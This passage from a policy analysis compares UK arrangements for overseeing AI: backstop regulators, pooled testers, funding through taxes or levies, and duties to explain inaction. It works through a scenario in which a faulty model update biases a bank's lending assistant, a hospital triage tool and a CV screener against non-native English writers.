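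A backstop can also cost less than two regulators doing the same work. In the earlier example, 100 employers use screening software that breaks discrimination law, and each regulator recognises a breach half the time.

| Arrangement | First regulator examines | Second regulator examines | Examinations in total | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 100 | None | 100 | 50 |
| Two regulators searching independently | 100 | 100 | 200 | 75 |
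| One regulator, with a backstop that checks the employers it cleared | 100 | 50 | 150 | 75 |

The backstop finds as many breaches as a second independent regulator, with a quarter fewer examinations overall. This works only if the first regulator keeps a list of what it examined and cleared. As with any overlap, the two regulators must also make different mistakes, and the first must not become less careful.

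### Where should the specialists work?

The reasons the CMA gave for rejecting a central pool of competition experts apply better to overseeing uses of AI than to testing models.

| CMA's reason for rejecting a pool | Testing AI models | Overseeing uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secondments arranged as needed are cheap and flexible | Weak: few regulators have testers to spare | Holds where a regulator has spare staff |
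| A pool has to be large and is costly to run | Weaker: the AI Security Institute already exists | Holds |
| Pooled staff would bring less knowledge of the industry to a case | Weak: one test of a model can serve every industry | Holds strongly |
| A regulator without its own experts would spot fewer cases | Holds: someone must first suspect the model | Holds strongly |

How much sector knowledge a regulator's staff need depends on the task. A competition investigator in the energy industry needs to understand energy networks, but an engineer testing whether a language model gives lower scores to non-native English would run much the same test for a bank, a hospital or an employer. It would be wasteful for three regulators each to recruit such an engineer.

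Secondments are also harder to arrange for AI, because the regulators that most need help would be asking others that are short of specialists too.

Even with a pool, each regulator would still need its own experts. An AI team of three or four people, like the rail regulator's small competition team, would give colleagues someone to report suspicions to. Its members would recognise when a problem with a product might come from the model, and would know what to ask the central testers.

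The centre could recruit the best people away from the regulators. The reverse happened when sector regulators offered competition staff higher salaries than the CMA did. A common pay scale would reduce this risk but raise pay in several organisations at once.

### Who should pay?

The FCA gets most of its money from the firms it regulates and the ICO from organisations that handle personal data, while taxpayers fund the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). These differences help explain why AI oversight is better staffed in some areas than in others. Industry funding also discourages regulators from investigating models, since one industry would pay for a correction that benefited others.

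The cost of a central model authority would depend heavily on how much it tried to do. Assuming each employee costs £150,000 a year including overheads, a team the size of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would cost £5.4 million a year. The 160 enforcement staff that several think tanks want for the EU would cost £24 million, which is more than the EHRC's whole budget. Neither figure includes computing power for tests.

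Taxpayers could fund the authority. The latest Budget gave another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Public money would keep the authority financially independent of developers, but a later government could freeze its budget, as has happened to the EHRC.

A levy on developers would place the cost on the companies whose models create the work. But only a few firms build the most capable models, and an authority that relied on three or four of them for funding might hesitate to drive one out of the country. Parliament could reduce this risk by fixing the levy for several years and collecting it through the Treasury. Exempting companies below a minimum size would protect small developers.

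An authority could also charge the company it is investigating, as the ICO can when it requires a report from an outside expert. These charges can fund work on a single case but not permanent staff, whom the authority needs before any case begins.

### Should regulators explain why they did not act?

Competition law already requires an annual report on cases in which a regulator used its other powers instead of its competition powers, but that duty may begin only after the regulator has, in practice, made its choice.

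For AI, the duty could instead start when a regulator receives a documented complaint or a report of a serious incident. If the regulator took no action within a set time, it would publish a short statement saying whether it lacked the power, lacked the staff, found no breach, or had more urgent work. Parliament could use these statements to tell whether a gap called for a new law or more money.

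British regulators can already explain such decisions well, as the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator did over the fee for recurring payments. The EU goes further by requiring the AI Office to explain to a national authority, within a deadline, any decision not to act on a suspected breach.

Writing explanations takes time away from cases, and regulators might produce standard paragraphs that reveal little. Publishing the reason for every rejected complaint could also damage a company that had done nothing wrong. A regulator could give full reasons to the complainant and the central authority and publish only the totals and the most important cases.

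### Three arrangements, one faulty update

The example of the bank, the hospital and the employer shows the effect of these choices most clearly. Suppose the bank is the first to notice that its lending assistant has started refusing more applicants who write in non-native English.

**Sector-led oversight** is close to the present arrangement. The bank switches off the assistant and tells the FCA, which checks that the bank reconsiders the refused applications. No law requires the FCA to warn the medical-device regulator, so the hospital keeps using its triage tool. The device regulator begins work only after a report about the patient with chest pain, and its experts may repeat tests the bank has already run. The employer keeps using the CV screener until a rejected candidate complains to the ICO or the EHRC. Even if each product maker fixed its own product, the flaw would remain in the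 model.

**A single AI regulator.** Here Parliament gives a new body power over both models and uses, while the FCA still supervises banks and medical-device law still applies. The bank reports the problem to the new regulator, which orders the developer to correct the model and warn every firm that builds on it. The warning could reach the hospital before any patient is harmed. But the new regulator must also decide whether hospitals should switch off the triage tool until the model is corrected. Switching it off could lengthen queues and endanger other patients, so the new regulator needs advice from the device regulator. If an urgent security incident occupies the new regulator's staff that week, action on all three products is delayed.

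**Shared powers with a central model authority.** Sector regulators oversee uses, and a central authority oversees models and any use that has no sector regulator. The FCA deals with the bank and has to tell the authority as soon as it suspects the model is at fault. The authority then makes the developer issue a warning and correct the fault. The device regulator decides what hospitals should do, and the authority handles the CV screener with advice from the EHRC. The weak point is the FCA's first report, because if its staff treat the refusals as a problem with one bank's settings, the authority may not learn of the fault until a second industry reports it.

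| | Sector-led | Single AI regulator | Shared powers with a model authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the bank's assistant | FCA | AI regulator and FCA | FCA |
| Acts on the hospital's tool | Medical-device regulator, after a report of harm | AI regulator, with the device regulator's advice | Medical-device regulator, after a warning |
| Acts on the employer's screener | ICO or EHRC, if someone complains | AI regulator | Model authority, with the EHRC's advice |
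| Acts on the model | ICO, on personal data only | AI regulator | Model authority |
| Who waits | Device regulator, ICO and EHRC, for a report or complaint | FCA and device regulator, for the AI regulator's findings | Model authority, for a sector regulator's first report |
| What is done twice | Tests of the same model, and questions to the developer | Supervision of the bank and of the triage tool | Some testing, of the model alone and again inside each product |

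Testing the model both alone and inside each product could be worth the cost. If the harm arose only when the model processed a particular hospital form, a test of the triage tool might catch what a central test would miss. The repeated tests under sector-led oversight are less useful because each regulator is looking for a cause that another may already have found.

The single regulator does best if it has plenty of staff and the flaw is the same everywhere. It does worst when it overlooks a flaw, because the FCA and the device regulator may have stopped looking for flaws in AI. Shared powers keep those regulators involved but depend on more rules: a duty to report, a deadline, a lead authority and a legal basis for sharing evidence. If Parliament created the model authority without those rules, each body could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem.

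All of this assumes that the developer can correct the model. The business committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly publish the weights of their models. If the three products used copies of such a model, neither a single AI regulator nor a model authority could get the flaw corrected in every copy. Either could test the model and warn the firms it knew about, but protecting the borrower, the patient and the job applicant would depend on the bodies that oversee the model's uses.
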